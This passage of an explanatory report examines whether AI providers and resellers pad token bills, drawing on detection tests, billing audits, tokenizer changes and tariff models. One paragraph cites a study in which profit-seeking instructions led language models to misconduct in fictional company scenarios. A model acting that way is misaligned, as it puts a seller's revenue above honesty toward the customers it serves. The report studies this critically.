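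Developers know how to remove this incentive to make wrong answers longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that changes the calculation so that making a wrong answer longer doesn't dilute its penalty. If a developer kept using the older formula, we couldn't tell from the formula alone whether it did so out of habit, because longer reasoning improved its benchmark scores, or because longer outputs brought in more revenue.

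Human preferences are another possible cause. Developers train *reward models* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the main model to score well with them. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward models and the preference data behind them often favour longer responses. But more recent evidence is mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. DeBERTa, an older type of model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. Training a model to score well with those four wouldn't obviously make it pad its answers,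 at least in mathematics.

Developers sometimes train a model to reason at greater length and get more text than they wanted. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report by the French developer Mistral on its models of that name, describes adding more examples of long reasoning to the training data of a general chat model. The model's scores on science and mathematics benchmarks improved, but it also began to reflect and backtrack excessively, which Mistral considered undesirable. If a developer accepts this trade-off for accuracy, customers billed per token also pay for the needless text.

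Billing could still influence training indirectly. A developer usually produces several versions of a model and chooses which to release. If it favoured versions that earned more per request, it would be selecting for longer outputs, even if revenue were not part of the training objective. It could also assign fewer engineers to shortening the model's reasoning. Outsiders would struggle to detect either decision.

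### Defaults, hidden instructions and markups

After training, the provider still makes choices that affect length, and these are easier to connect to revenue. But the motive can be hard to infer, as a change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, saying that very long delays could make the program appear frozen. It later called the change a mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists it as one of three changes behind users' complaints about quality.

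This default reduced token use, so it wasn't an attempt to raise bills. It would have reduced the computing Anthropic used for flat-rate subscribers, but that isn't evidence that saving money was the reason. The complaints show that some users prefer the extra reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that people on the Pro plan couldn't change the effort level in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. In the terms of Gundogan and colleagues' model, the inconvenience of customizing was effectively unlimited for these users, and their only alternative to the default was to leave. Anthropic also planned to test high effort as the default for its Teams and Enterprise customers, even though this would use more tokens.

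A provider could also lengthen output more directly, with a hidden instruction to reason at length. Customers might never find out, since they see neither the instruction nor the reasoning. Sun and colleagues described this as a risk, not as something they had caught a provider doing. The extra revenue from such an instruction also seems limited. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* tested provider-side methods of lengthening output on four models and found that intensifying a method increased length a lot at first, with much smaller changes after that. Combining two methods usually lengthened output less than their separate effects would suggest.

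An agent vendor may have a stronger incentive than the model's developer to use extra tokens. Suppose the vendor buys tokens from a developer and resells them at a 20% markup. It earns $0.80 if a task uses $4 of tokens and $2 if the same task uses $10. Token use depends partly on the vendor's *harness*, its own software around the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of a completed software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model, so a gap between $4 and $10 is realistic. If the vendor charged a fixed price for the task, using the expensive harness would cost it an extra $6.

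Using more agents also multiplies token use. A vendor can have one agent plan the work, several carry it out and another check it, each with its own instructions and copy of the context. The additional agents sometimes improve the result, but a vendor with a percentage markup earns more from each one even when they don't, and customers who see only the total can't tell which agents were useful.

### A habit, or a source of revenue?

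Much of the evidence points to technical causes. The models that Min and colleagues studied are free to download, and they overthink even when run on a researcher's own computer, where no one is charged per token. This doesn't completely rule out a commercial influence on their training, since some developers of open models also sell access by the token. Per-token billing also can't by itself explain why some models use so many more tokens than others, because all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested were sold by the token.

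But overthinking that has a technical cause can still persist because it is profitable. The customer in the earlier example buys 10 million tokens a month at $10 per million, and they cost the provider $4 per million. If all of them were reasoning tokens, a tool that removed 26% would cut the customer's monthly bill by $26 and the provider's profit by $15.60. The provider would be better off not installing it unless the lower bill brought in enough new business. If tokens sold at cost, the provider would lose nothing by installing the tool, and under a fixed price it would save $10.40 a month. The overthinking has the same technical cause in all three cases, but the provider has a financial reason to leave it alone only when it charges per token at a price above cost.

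No published study appears to have tested whether this happens. The closest is perhaps *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which ran 3,600 trials in fictional company scenarios and found that instructions to pursue profit can lead language models to engage in misconduct. It examined the models' judgement rather than the length of their answers, and no model's output affected a real bill. Still, it suggests that a seller's commercial aims can influence a model through its instructions.

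Researchers could test this more directly by sending identical requests to several hosts of the same open model and checking whether hosts with higher profit margins return longer answers. They could also compare one host's answers before and after it changes its price per token. Both tests would need fixed reasoning settings and many repetitions of each request. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, token spending varied by a factor of 1.34 between runs of an identical task, so 10% padding could easily go unnoticed in a small sample.

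## Is there evidence that AI providers pad their bills?

Researchers, auditors and customers have not shown that any provider padded its bills on purpose, but they have found suspiciously long answers, charges above list price and many billing errors. The evidence is somewhat stronger against resellers than against the companies that develop the models, perhaps because resellers are easier to test, since an outsider can compare their answers and charges with those of the original service.

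### A test for padded answers

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tested 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models. A model ends an answer by choosing a special stop token. The first push towards longer answers makes that choice much less likely at each step, but later pushes change it little, and the test relies on this difference. In the laboratory, hidden interventions by the provider made answers more than ten times as long on average, usually with little loss of accuracy.

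The researchers sent each service 20 multiple-choice questions twice in separate requests, once alone and once with a sentence asking the model to show its reasoning step by step. The added sentence might lengthen an answer from 50 tokens to 150 if the service wasn't padding its answers, or from 500 to 600 if it already was.

A question scored 0 if the added sentence made the answer more than 60% longer, 1 if it made the answer longer by 60% or less, and 2 if the answer got no longer. The researchers flagged a service if its three highest scores added up to 3 or more. A provider that recognized the added sentence and stopped padding that request would look worse, because the two answers would then be closer in length.

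They had first tried the test on four open models that they padded themselves, varying the share of padded requests from none to all. The average detection score, which is the alarm rate averaged over that whole range, was 85.1% with 20 questions and 94.4% with 50. It isn't the chance of catching any particular provider, because one that pads every request is easier to catch than one that pads a few.

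The average false-alarm rate stayed below 2% whether the honest model had no standing instructions, an instruction to be helpful or an instruction to avoid offensive content. The highest rate for any one model was 7.3%, for Qwen3-32B with the instruction to be helpful.

On the live services, the results depended heavily on which model the seller advertised:

| Advertised model | Services tested | Scores | Services flagged |
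|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 0, 3 | 1 |
| Codex auto-review | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the laboratory error rates apply, seven flags among 15 services are far too many to explain by chance. A false-positive rate of 2% would produce an average of 0.3 false alarms, and a rate of 7.3% would produce about one. But the researchers set their thresholds using open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and newer GPT models may respond differently to a request for step-by-step reasoning. Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly 3, the minimum for a flag, which a service can reach with modest increases on three of the 20 questions.

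All 15 services tested were third-party sellers, so there is no result from OpenAI's own service to show how an unaltered GPT-5.4 mini scores. Of two sellers of GPT-5.6 Luna, one scored 0 and the other 3, so the model's normal behavior doesn't easily explain every flag. The difference could come from different settings or from a seller secretly supplying a different model.

The test didn't cover hidden reasoning, because the researchers assumed that buyers could see every output token they paid for. An honest service could appear to pad its token counts if they include hidden reasoning. For example, if the added sentence doubles an answer from 100 tokens to 200 and the model also uses 200 tokens of hidden reasoning each time, the reported count rises by only a third, from 300 to 400, so the question scores 1. This could affect the GPT-5 services but not those selling GPT-4o mini, which isn't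 a reasoning model, and that would fit the pattern in the table.

Even a correct flag wouldn't show why the provider lengthened the output or how many extra tokens customers paid for. The researchers' definition covers any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the output, including one that the provider says improves quality. A reseller that added an instruction to explain answers thoroughly might trigger the test without intending to raise anyone's bill. The researchers say their results aren't conclusive evidence of deliberate padding, and they kept the services anonymous.

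### Charges above the listed price

A gateway is a reseller that offers several developers' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They ran a scripted 25-turn conversation five times for each model on each gateway, then multiplied the reported tokens by the gateway's published prices and compared the result with the actual charge.

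For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their own prices and token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more. Lin and colleagues also list six overcharges on other models, including ones of 9.9% and 15.5%.

The gateway with the 62.8% gap reported about as many tokens as the others, so it probably wasn't padding its token count. It charged more per token than its listed price, like the Athens taxi drivers who charged the night rate during the day. The gateway's motive is less clear than the drivers', because an out-of-date price list would produce the same gap.

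A gateway could also inflate its token count and still charge the expected amount, because that amount is calculated from the count it reports. One gateway that charged exactly the expected amount reported about 365,000 GPT-4o output tokens, 82% more than the roughly 201,000 that OpenAI's own service reported for the same script. No other gateway reported nearly as many. Longer answers, a substituted model or a false count could each explain the difference.

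The calculation also allows for gateways that don't pass on discounts for cached input. Seven of the ten had no cached tokens in the billing comparison, although six of those seven reported some cached input when running the same script. A gateway may therefore receive a discount from the developer and charge its customers the full price. Doing so doesn't violate published prices, but it can be expensive for customers who run agents, which resend the same context at every step.

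Some gateways may also have supplied cheaper models than customers asked for. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize models from their answers. It identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13% of answers from one gateway. Secretly substituting a cheaper model is skimping rather than padding, but it deceives customers about what they are buying, which makes the gateway's token counts harder to trust.

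### The $1.7 million in disputed charges

The largest published estimate of billing errors comes from Vaudit, a start-up that audits companies' AI bills. In June 2026 the news site The Information reported that Vaudit had found about $1.7 million in overcharges. According to Outlook Business, Vaudit had reviewed $34 million of invoices from 60 companies between March and June. Panasonic, HP and Honda were among the companies affected. Most of the problems involved Anthropic's Claude Code, though Vaudit also flagged invoices for OpenAI services.

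Anthropic and OpenAI denied that billing errors were occurring and said they had seen no evidence for the claims. But Outlook Business also reports that they and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft repaid about 80% of the charges customers disputed. A seller may refund a large customer to keep its business, so a repayment isn't necessarily an admission of error.

According to Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), the company takes records of individual requests from the customer's own systems and recounts the tokens with the provider's tokenizers. It then compares the result with the provider's billing data and the prices in the customer's contract. It looks for errors such as cached input billed as new, unfinished answers billed as complete, and charges for a different model from the one used.

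Retries were the most common pattern. An agent fails at a step, repeats it and fails again, and the customer pays for every attempt. Outlook Business attributes the overbilling to these retries, but Vaudit treats them as waste caused by the customer's own software and doesn't claim refunds for them, because the provider did run the requests. To the buyer, retries look much like over-generation, but the provider may have had no part in causing them. Neither account makes clear how much of the $1.7 million, if any, consists of retries.

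Vaudit attributes the largest share of the errors to providers rather than customers. In April 2026 it found a cluster of requests that had gone to the wrong model, which made up between a quarter and a third of the overcharges it flagged that month. Vaudit says Anthropic later confirmed a routing problem in the same period. That gives some outside support to part of the finding and suggests that these overcharges were accidental rather than deliberate.

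The total is 5% of the spending reviewed, but this isn't a reliable estimate for AI customers in general because companies that suspect their bills are wrong are more likely to hire an auditor. Vaudit also has a financial interest in finding errors. Its *You're Tracking Token Usage. Nobody's Verifying the Bill* advertises a fee of 30% of verified recoveries. If customers recovered 80% of the $1.7 million on those terms, Vaudit would earn about $408,000.

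Vaudit doesn't report any errors in the customers' favour, and a company that earns its fee from refunds has little reason to look for them. It's therefore best to read the 5% as total overcharges, with no undercharges subtracted. Carelessness would be the likely explanation if overcharges and undercharges were about equal, but a large imbalance would look more suspicious.

The method is also much better at finding mistakes than at finding deliberate padding. Vaudit says that providers usually pay when their own records contradict the bill. A provider that invented hidden reasoning tokens could put the same false number in its usage report and on its invoice, so the two would match.

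### Errors in both directions

In November 2026, OpenAI made a large error in its customers' favour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error*, reports that the company had undercounted subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol since launching the models that month. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol, which implies that OpenAI had counted only about 71% of Astra use and 80% of Sol use. The company didn't charge for the difference and gave subscribers a one-time usage reset, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026).

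The error affected subscription allowances, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of per-token invoices. But it shows that a leading developer can undercount usage by a fifth or more. Such errors are probably less visible than overcharges, because customers have little reason to complain about them. OpenAI's error became public because correcting it made subscriptions run out sooner.

Other billing errors favored the provider. In January 2026 some people who bought Claude subscriptions paid two or three times without getting access. Anthropic's *New Subscription Activation & Payment Issues* (2026) promised refunds to everyone charged incorrectly. *Anthropic's Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried in July to charge a South Korean developer $1.6 million and then $16.6 million, although his account showed that he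 owed nothing. Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system and said it had taken no money, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

Vaudit describes a case that comes closer to over-reporting, because the token count itself was wrong. In March 2026 a developer documented a thousandfold error in token accounting on Amazon Bedrock, which turned a $50 test into a $58,000 bill. Amazon fixed the error after he sent it the data. The error was probably not deliberate, since it was so easy to notice. Padding of 5% or 10% would be much harder to find, so public reports of huge mistakes are a poor guide to how common small overcharges are.

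A company's response to a billing error can reveal more about its incentives than the error itself. The software vendor MindStudio recounts a Claude Code fault that led to extra charges when a customer's recent code history contained the text "hermes.md". Anthropic's support staff acknowledged the fault three times but refused a refund. The company reversed its decision after posts about the case drew more than two million views. The fault was probably accidental, but the refusal would have let Anthropic keep the money. A company that corrects undercharges promptly but refunds overcharges only under pressure will profit from errors even if none are deliberate.

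### New tokenizers

The 30% rise in token counts from Anthropic's newer tokenizer is a much larger effect than Vaudit's 5%, although Anthropic discloses it.

What a developer does to its prices when it changes its tokenizer is better evidence of motive than the count. Take again the customer who uses 10 million tokens a month at $10 per million, with a cost to the provider of $4 per million. If the cost per token stays the same, a tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens has these effects:

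| Tokenizer and price | Tokens | Price per million | Customer's bill | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tokenizer | 10 million | $10.00 | $100 | $60 |
| New, price unchanged | 13 million | $10.00 | $130 | $78 |
| New, profit unchanged | 13 million | $8.62 | $112 | $60 |
| New, bill unchanged | 13 million | $7.69 | $100 | $48 |

A developer that kept its price per token the same would earn $18 more from this customer each month. It would have to cut the price by about 14% to leave its profit unchanged, and by about 23% to leave the customer's bill unchanged.

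An unchanged price still wouldn't prove that the developer adopted the tokenizer to make money. New tokenizers usually come with new models, which may give better answers or need fewer words to reach them. The News International reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 gets better results than its predecessors with fewer output tokens. Customers therefore need to compare the cost of a finished task before and after the change.

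### What would show intent?

None of the cases above rests on a regulator's finding, a court ruling or a whistleblower's account of deliberate padding. Lawsuits over subscription limits concern how much usage a fixed price includes, not padding. An internal instruction to lengthen answers for revenue, or server logs showing fewer tokens than the provider billed, would be much stronger evidence than anything an outsider can measure.

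Some behaviour is evidence against padding. Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort, which Fortune reported was meant to save tokens. The change would have reduced Anthropic's revenue from customers who paid by the token. But a provider that is short of computing capacity has less to gain from padding, and it might behave differently once it had capacity to spare.

Better records could settle whether a bill is accurate, although systems such as the one Du, Feng and Zhu (2026) propose in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* need the provider's cooperation. The records still wouldn't establish the motive for a long answer.

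## Does a fixed fee reduce padding in AI services?

Nobody can measure how much padding a different tariff would remove, because no cases of padding have been proven. Researchers can still measure what extra computing costs and what it adds to the bill, then calculate which tariffs would make the extra computing profitable. Feng and Stiller, who have done this in the most detail, calculate that a fixed price would often lead suppliers to compute less, but that adding a fixed fee to the usual token price would not.

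In their model, a user buys an answer from a model firm, which pays a cloud company to run the AI model. Either the model firm or the cloud company decides how many attempts the AI model makes at each request. The service returns the first attempt that passes a set of screening tests, or nothing if they all fail, and the user never sees the other attempts.

Under metered billing, the user pays

b + p × H,

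where b is a base charge, H is the number of intermediate tokens (reasoning and discarded attempts) and p is the price of each. This is a two-part tariff with a fee for each request. The alternative is a fixed price P, which stays the same however many attempts the model makes. To compare the two fairly, Feng and Stiller set P to the average metered bill for a mix of requests, half with one attempt and half with eight.

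### Who chooses the computing, and who pays for it

Suppose a supplier is considering more attempts. Let R be the extra token charges the user would pay under metered billing, and K the extra cost of running the model, which the cloud pays. If the model firm rents computing by the hour, let G be the extra rent it pays. If the two suppliers share revenue instead, the cloud gets a fraction α of the user's bill. The table shows the gain from the extra attempts to the supplier that chooses whether to make them.

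| How the firm pays the cloud | Who chooses | Gain under metered billing | Gain under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Model firm | R − G | −G |
| By the hour | Cloud | G − K | G − K |
| Flat fee for capacity | Model firm | R | 0 |
| Flat fee for capacity | Cloud | −K | −K |
| Share of revenue | Model firm | (1 − α) × R | 0 |
| Share of revenue | Cloud | α × R − K | −K |

The base charge b appears nowhere in the table, because the user pays it whether the model makes one attempt or eight.

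An AI developer that rents hardware by the hour gains R − G from extra attempts under metered billing, where R is the added revenue and G is the added rent, and loses G under a fixed price. Rent plays the role that marginal cost plays in the ordinary case. Much the same applies to a developer that owns its hardware and to an application vendor that buys tokens from a developer. For all of them, extra computing brings in revenue under metered billing but only adds expense under a fixed price.

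If the cloud provider chooses the number of hours and charges by the hour, it gains G − K from padding whatever tariff the user is on. It would therefore want to pad the hours even for users on a fixed price. The model firm would then pay for the padding, at least until it raised its own price.

A model firm that pays a flat fee or shares its revenue bears none of the cost of extra attempts. Under metered billing, it wants more attempts at any token price above zero, so cutting the price to marginal cost wouldn't change its preference. Under a fixed price, it is indifferent to the number of attempts, but might still choose eight to look more accurate, which is the motive in Gundogan and colleagues' model. Feng and Stiller show that if the firm bears any of the extra cost, it strictly prefers fewer attempts under a fixed price.

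The table shows only what the chooser would prefer. The other supplier can refuse a job that would lose it money, and these refusals matter in the experiment.

### One attempt or eight

Feng and Stiller tested five set-ups of open models on 106 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They allowed either one or eight attempts at each problem and ran every test three times. Three of the set-ups had published token prices, so Feng and Stiller could calculate what a user would have paid for them.

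When the computers handled one problem at a time, going from one attempt to eight multiplied the user's bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost of generating the attempts by only 1.3 to 2.0. The user pays for the tokens in all eight attempts, but the hardware generates them together, so the extra seven add fairly little to the cost.

The clearest result is for Qwen3.8 with its reasoning mode off. These are the figures for 1,000 requests in the first run, with up to sixteen problems processed together and the suppliers splitting the revenue equally:

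| Tariff and attempts | User's bill | Cost | Model firm's profit | Cloud's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, one attempt | $14.27 | $18.67 | $7.13 | −$11.54 |
| Metered, eight attempts | $98.55 | $37.15 | $49.27 | $12.13 |
| Fixed price, one attempt | $57.77 | $18.67 | $28.89 | $10.22 |
| Fixed price, eight attempts | $57.77 | $37.15 | $28.89 | −$8.26 |

Under metered billing, both suppliers earn more from eight attempts than from one, and the cloud provider would refuse to offer the service with only one. Under the fixed price, the cloud provider would refuse to make eight. If the user is willing to buy either service, the suppliers therefore settle on eight attempts under metered billing and one under the fixed price, regardless of which supplier chooses the number. The other two runs gave the same result.

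With the reasoning mode on, the pattern was the same except in one run. In that run, the cloud could profit from either number of attempts at the fixed price, and the model firm had no reason to prefer one number over the other. For the third model, Qwen3.5, the suppliers wouldn't have offered a service under either tariff.

Feng and Stiller calculated what profit-seeking suppliers would do rather than observing real suppliers. They measured tokens, running time and correct answers, and assumed costs such as $2.40 for an hour of graphics processor (GPU) time. The result for Qwen3.8 without reasoning still holds if the cloud's share of revenue is between about 39% and 60%, or if an hour of GPU time costs between about $2.00 and $3.08. But the models are small, the contract terms are invented, and the suppliers can choose only between one attempt and eight. The suppliers also report their token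 counts honestly throughout, so the experiment tests over-generation, not over-reporting.

A provider that loses money on its customers may still have a strong reason to pad their bills, so overall profits are a poor guide to its incentives. In the first two rows of the table, a single attempt brings in $14.27 at the metered price and costs $18.67, so the provider loses money on it. Seven more attempts bring in another $84.28 and cost only $18.48. The price of those extra tokens is more than four times their marginal cost.

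### How far must the token price fall?

Feng and Stiller compare a metered bill with a fully fixed one. The next table uses their figures to add tariffs in between, for a single company that runs both the model and the hardware, again for 1,000 requests. The company charges half the metered bill plus half the fixed price in the third row, and a fifth of the metered bill plus four-fifths of the fixed price in the fourth.

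| Tariff | Bill, one attempt | Bill, eight attempts | Profit, one attempt | Profit, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | $14.27 | $98.55 | −$4.40 | $61.40 |
| Metered, plus a $20 fee | $34.27 | $118.55 | $15.60 | $81.40 |
| Half the token price, larger fee | $36.02 | $78.16 | $17.35 | $41.01 |
| A fifth of the token price, larger fee | $49.07 | $65.93 | $30.40 | $28.78 |
| Fixed price | $57.77 | $57.77 | $39.10 | $20.62 |

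The company gains $65.80 from the extra attempts under the metered tariff, and adding a $20 fixed fee does not change that gain. Halving the token price cuts the gain to $23.66, but the company still earns more from eight attempts than from one. It prefers one attempt only when the token price falls below about 22% of its original level. A modest subscription fee with a modest discount on tokens would leave the price well above that level.

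An added fee can still affect which services are offered. In another version of the contract, the model firm pays the cloud company a flat $28.89 per thousand requests. With metered billing, the firm would lose money on one attempt and the cloud company would lose money on eight, so users get no service, even though eight attempts would earn the two companies a combined $61.40. An extra $15 fee would raise the one-attempt bill to $29.27, enough for the firm to break even, but the cloud company would still refuse to make eight attempts. Users would therefore get a one-attempt service, and the firm's incentive to bill for extra tokens would not change.

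Setting the token price at marginal cost is also difficult because marginal cost changes with how many problems the computers process at once. In the first run with Qwen3.8, seven extra attempts took 76.1 seconds of GPU time per request when the computers worked on one problem at a time, but 26.9 seconds when they worked on up to sixteen. Across all the comparisons, processing problems together cut the extra time by 12% to 76%. A price that only just covered the cost of extra tokens in the slower arrangement would therefore earn a profit on them in the faster one.

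Feng and Stiller prove that cheaper computing can even make the overall result worse. If a cloud company chooses the number of attempts and takes a share of metered revenue, cheaper computing can make extra attempts newly profitable, and the waste can exceed the saving. With a fixed price, the cloud company keeps making one attempt, so no extra waste offsets the saving.

For similar reasons, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* treats a marginal-cost price plus an access fee as an idealized benchmark rather than a workable rule. Requests that run at the same time share the cost of the hardware, so there is no obvious cost for each one. In the paper's test of a small model on a laptop, processing a request with about 65,000 tokens of context cost 237 times as much from scratch as with the context already cached. A provider would need separate prices for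 cached and uncached input and would have to keep them up to date.

### Are the extra attempts padding?

A tariff that reduces computing may not reduce padding, because some of the computing it cuts may be worth paying for. In the first Qwen3.8 run, eight attempts produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more incorrect ones than one attempt did across the 106 problems. The service had returned nothing for many of these problems when it made only one attempt.

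The extra computing cost about $1.96 for the whole set, or 10.3 cents per additional correct answer. Users also have to put up with the additional wrong answers and a longer wait. Let v be what a correct answer is worth to the user, d the loss from a wrong one, and h the cost of waiting an hour. The extra attempts are worth having if

v > 0.103 + 0.421 × d + 2.97 × h.

The 0.421 is the number of new wrong answers for each new correct one (8 divided by 19). The 2.97 corresponds to an extra wait of about 32 minutes per request, which seems to include time spent queuing behind other problems in the test.

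Above this threshold, the eight attempts that suppliers choose under metered billing are the better choice, and the fixed price leads them to make too few. Below it, the extra attempts are over-generation, which the fixed price prevents.

Users won't buy a service priced above its value to them, though, and this narrows the range in which the fixed price is better. Suppose wrong answers and delays do no harm. The threshold is then 10.3 cents, but a user wouldn't buy the eight-attempt service at its metered price unless a correct answer was worth at least 15.1 cents. Anyone who buys it therefore gets extra attempts that are worth more than they cost to produce, even though the bill may be much higher than that cost.

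The answer changes if waiting costs the user a dollar an hour. The threshold rises to $3.07, but the user will buy the metered service if a correct answer is worth more than $1.67. Someone who values a correct answer at $2 would buy the metered service and get extra attempts that cost more in computing and waiting than they were worth. The fixed price would be better for this user. It would also be better for someone who values a correct answer at $1.30, who would buy the one-attempt service at the fixed price but find the metered one too expensive.

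The threshold varies a lot between models. In one run, the small programming model Qwen2.5-Coder produced 1.8 new wrong answers for each new correct one. If a wrong answer cost the user a dollar and waiting were free, eight attempts would be worthwhile only if a correct answer were worth more than about $1.84. In the same run with Nemotron, the threshold would be about 25 cents. A provider that sells many kinds of work at one price can't be on the right side of the threshold for all of them.

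*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off between wordiness under per-token billing and lower quality under subscriptions, but Feng and Stiller quantify the point where one problem becomes worse than the other.

### Fees that sort customers

In the best-known theory of two-part tariffs for AI, by Bergemann and colleagues, the tariffs are meant to sort customers rather than to reduce padding. The seller doesn't know how much each customer values its tokens, so it offers a choice of plans. Heavy users choose a large fee with cheap tokens, while light users choose a small fee with more expensive tokens.

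The paper has a numerical example in which an index from 0 to 1 summarizes how much a customer gains from tokens. Customers below one-third buy nothing. For the rest, the most profitable plans look like this:

| Customer's index | Fixed fee | Price per token, as a multiple of marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |

Under a standard assumption about how customers differ, the markup on each token in the paper's formula falls as demand rises, and only the fee goes up, although the abstract of this February 2025 version mentions higher markups for heavier users. Under the formula, padding would earn a provider the most per token from the lightest customers. The heaviest would pay marginal cost, so the provider would gain nothing by generating extra tokens for them.

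That protection is a side effect, because a monopolist would offer these plans even if every customer could verify token counts perfectly. The model includes moral hazard, but the hidden action is the customer's choice of how to divide tokens between tasks, according to conference slides by Bergemann and colleagues.

We also can't tell from the theory whether today's prices reward padding. TSE takes developers' plain per-token prices as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, because in the model a linear price maximizes total value. But a linear price does so only if it equals marginal cost, and it can be several times higher, as it was for the extra attempts with Qwen3.8.

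In the later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, customers spend a prepaid budget on tokens priced at marginal cost. If a customer always spends the whole budget, over-generation uses it up sooner but earns the provider nothing. Over-reporting uses up the budget without producing tokens, so the provider saves the cost of real tokens that the customer would otherwise have used. Subscriptions with an allowance work similarly.

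### Subscriptions with an allowance

Subscriptions with a usage quota are probably the most common way to sell AI products to the public. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) examined the price pages of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies in September 2026. Of the 29 products with public prices, 16 were mainly sold this way. Another 23 products had no public price, so the true proportion could be quite different.

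Suppose a plan costs $100 a month, includes 10 million tokens and charges $10 for each additional million. Tokens cost the provider $4 per million, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how padding by 10% changes the provider's monthly profit.

| Subscriber | Over-generate by 10% | Over-report by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Needs 5 million tokens | −$2.00 | $0 |
| Needs 9.5 million | +$0.70 | +$4.50 |
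| Needs 12 million and pays for the excess | +$7.20 | +$12.00 |
| Needs 12 million but stops at the limit | $0 | +$3.64 |

The provider earns nothing by padding the token count of a subscriber who never gets near the limit, and it loses money by generating extra tokens for them. When a subscriber pays for excess use, each additional token earns the provider as much as it would without a subscription.

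An honest count would leave the second subscriber half a million tokens below the limit, but padding raises the total to 10.45 million and results in a $4.50 charge. The provider pays for all the needless tokens but can bill only for those beyond the limit. At these prices, padding by 10% is profitable for anyone who needs more than about 94% of the allowance. If the provider over-reports instead, the threshold is about 91%.

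The last subscriber never pays more than $100, so over-generation brings in no extra revenue. Over-reporting still benefits the provider, because the subscriber hits the limit after only 9.09 million real tokens and the provider avoids generating the rest. This is skimping, since the same fee now buys less. A fixed fee removes the reward for false counts only if the count doesn't also determine when the service stops.

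Running out early may also persuade a subscriber to upgrade. Moving from Claude's $20 plan to its $100 plan brings in another $80 a month. If a million needless tokens cost the provider $4, generating them would be worthwhile as long as they raised the chance of that upgrade by more than 5 percentage points, before counting the cost of serving the larger plan. But the provider would risk losing frustrated subscribers.

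GitHub Copilot's subscription fees discourage padding only for customers who don't use up their included credits. The $10 plan includes $10 of credits and the $39 plan includes $39. A customer on the $10 plan who uses $25 of tokens, and buys extra credits to cover the excess, pays $25, the same as they would with no subscription. In symbols, the fee F equals p × A, so the bill is the larger of F and p × q, which is ordinary per-token billing with a minimum charge.

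Companies can share credits between employees, which changes whose usage a provider can profit from padding. Suppose two employees each have $19 of credits, and one uses $9 while the other uses $25. With separate allowances, the company would owe another $6, and padding the heavier user's count by 10% would add $2.50. With shared credits, the same padding would raise their total from $34 to $36.50, which is still below the $38 limit, so it would add nothing to the bill. But once a company has used up its shared credits, padding any employee's count adds to the bill, even if that employee hardly uses the service.

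The financial harm from padding also depends on whether unused allowance carries over. Gupta found that the video service HeyGen lets customers keep unused credits, while the image generator Midjourney doesn't let them keep unused fast processing time. If the allowance expires, padding costs nothing to a subscriber who would have left that allowance unused, but if it carries over, needless tokens this month can lead to an extra charge later.

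A provider can also make an allowance run out sooner by changing how much of it each token uses, without changing the token count. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes complaints in December 2026 after OpenAI corrected its undercounting of GPT-6.2 usage. One subscriber had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. OpenAI had also merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and users had no clear way to see how far their tokens would go. A subscriber who sees only the percentage of the allowance left has even less to check than a customer who sees a token count, though these complaints weren't evidence of padding.

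### What GitHub's change could reveal

All of this is still theory and calculation. Nobody appears to have published a field study of how a change in an AI provider's tariff affected token counts.

GitHub's switch from charging by the request to charging by the token is a promising case for studying whether a fixed fee reduces padding. Under the old tariff, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same, and GitHub says it absorbed much of the rising cost, so longer sessions cost GitHub money. Since 1 June 2026, monthly subscribers have paid for longer sessions out of their credits. Annual subscribers stayed on the old tariff until their plans ran out, so for some months GitHub had customers on both tariffs using the same product.

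Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. People who choose an annual plan may use the product differently. GitHub also raised the number of requests it deducts for particular models on the annual plans, starting the same day. Business customers received extra credits from June to August ($30 instead of $19 on the cheaper plan), which would have hidden some of the new tariff's effect.

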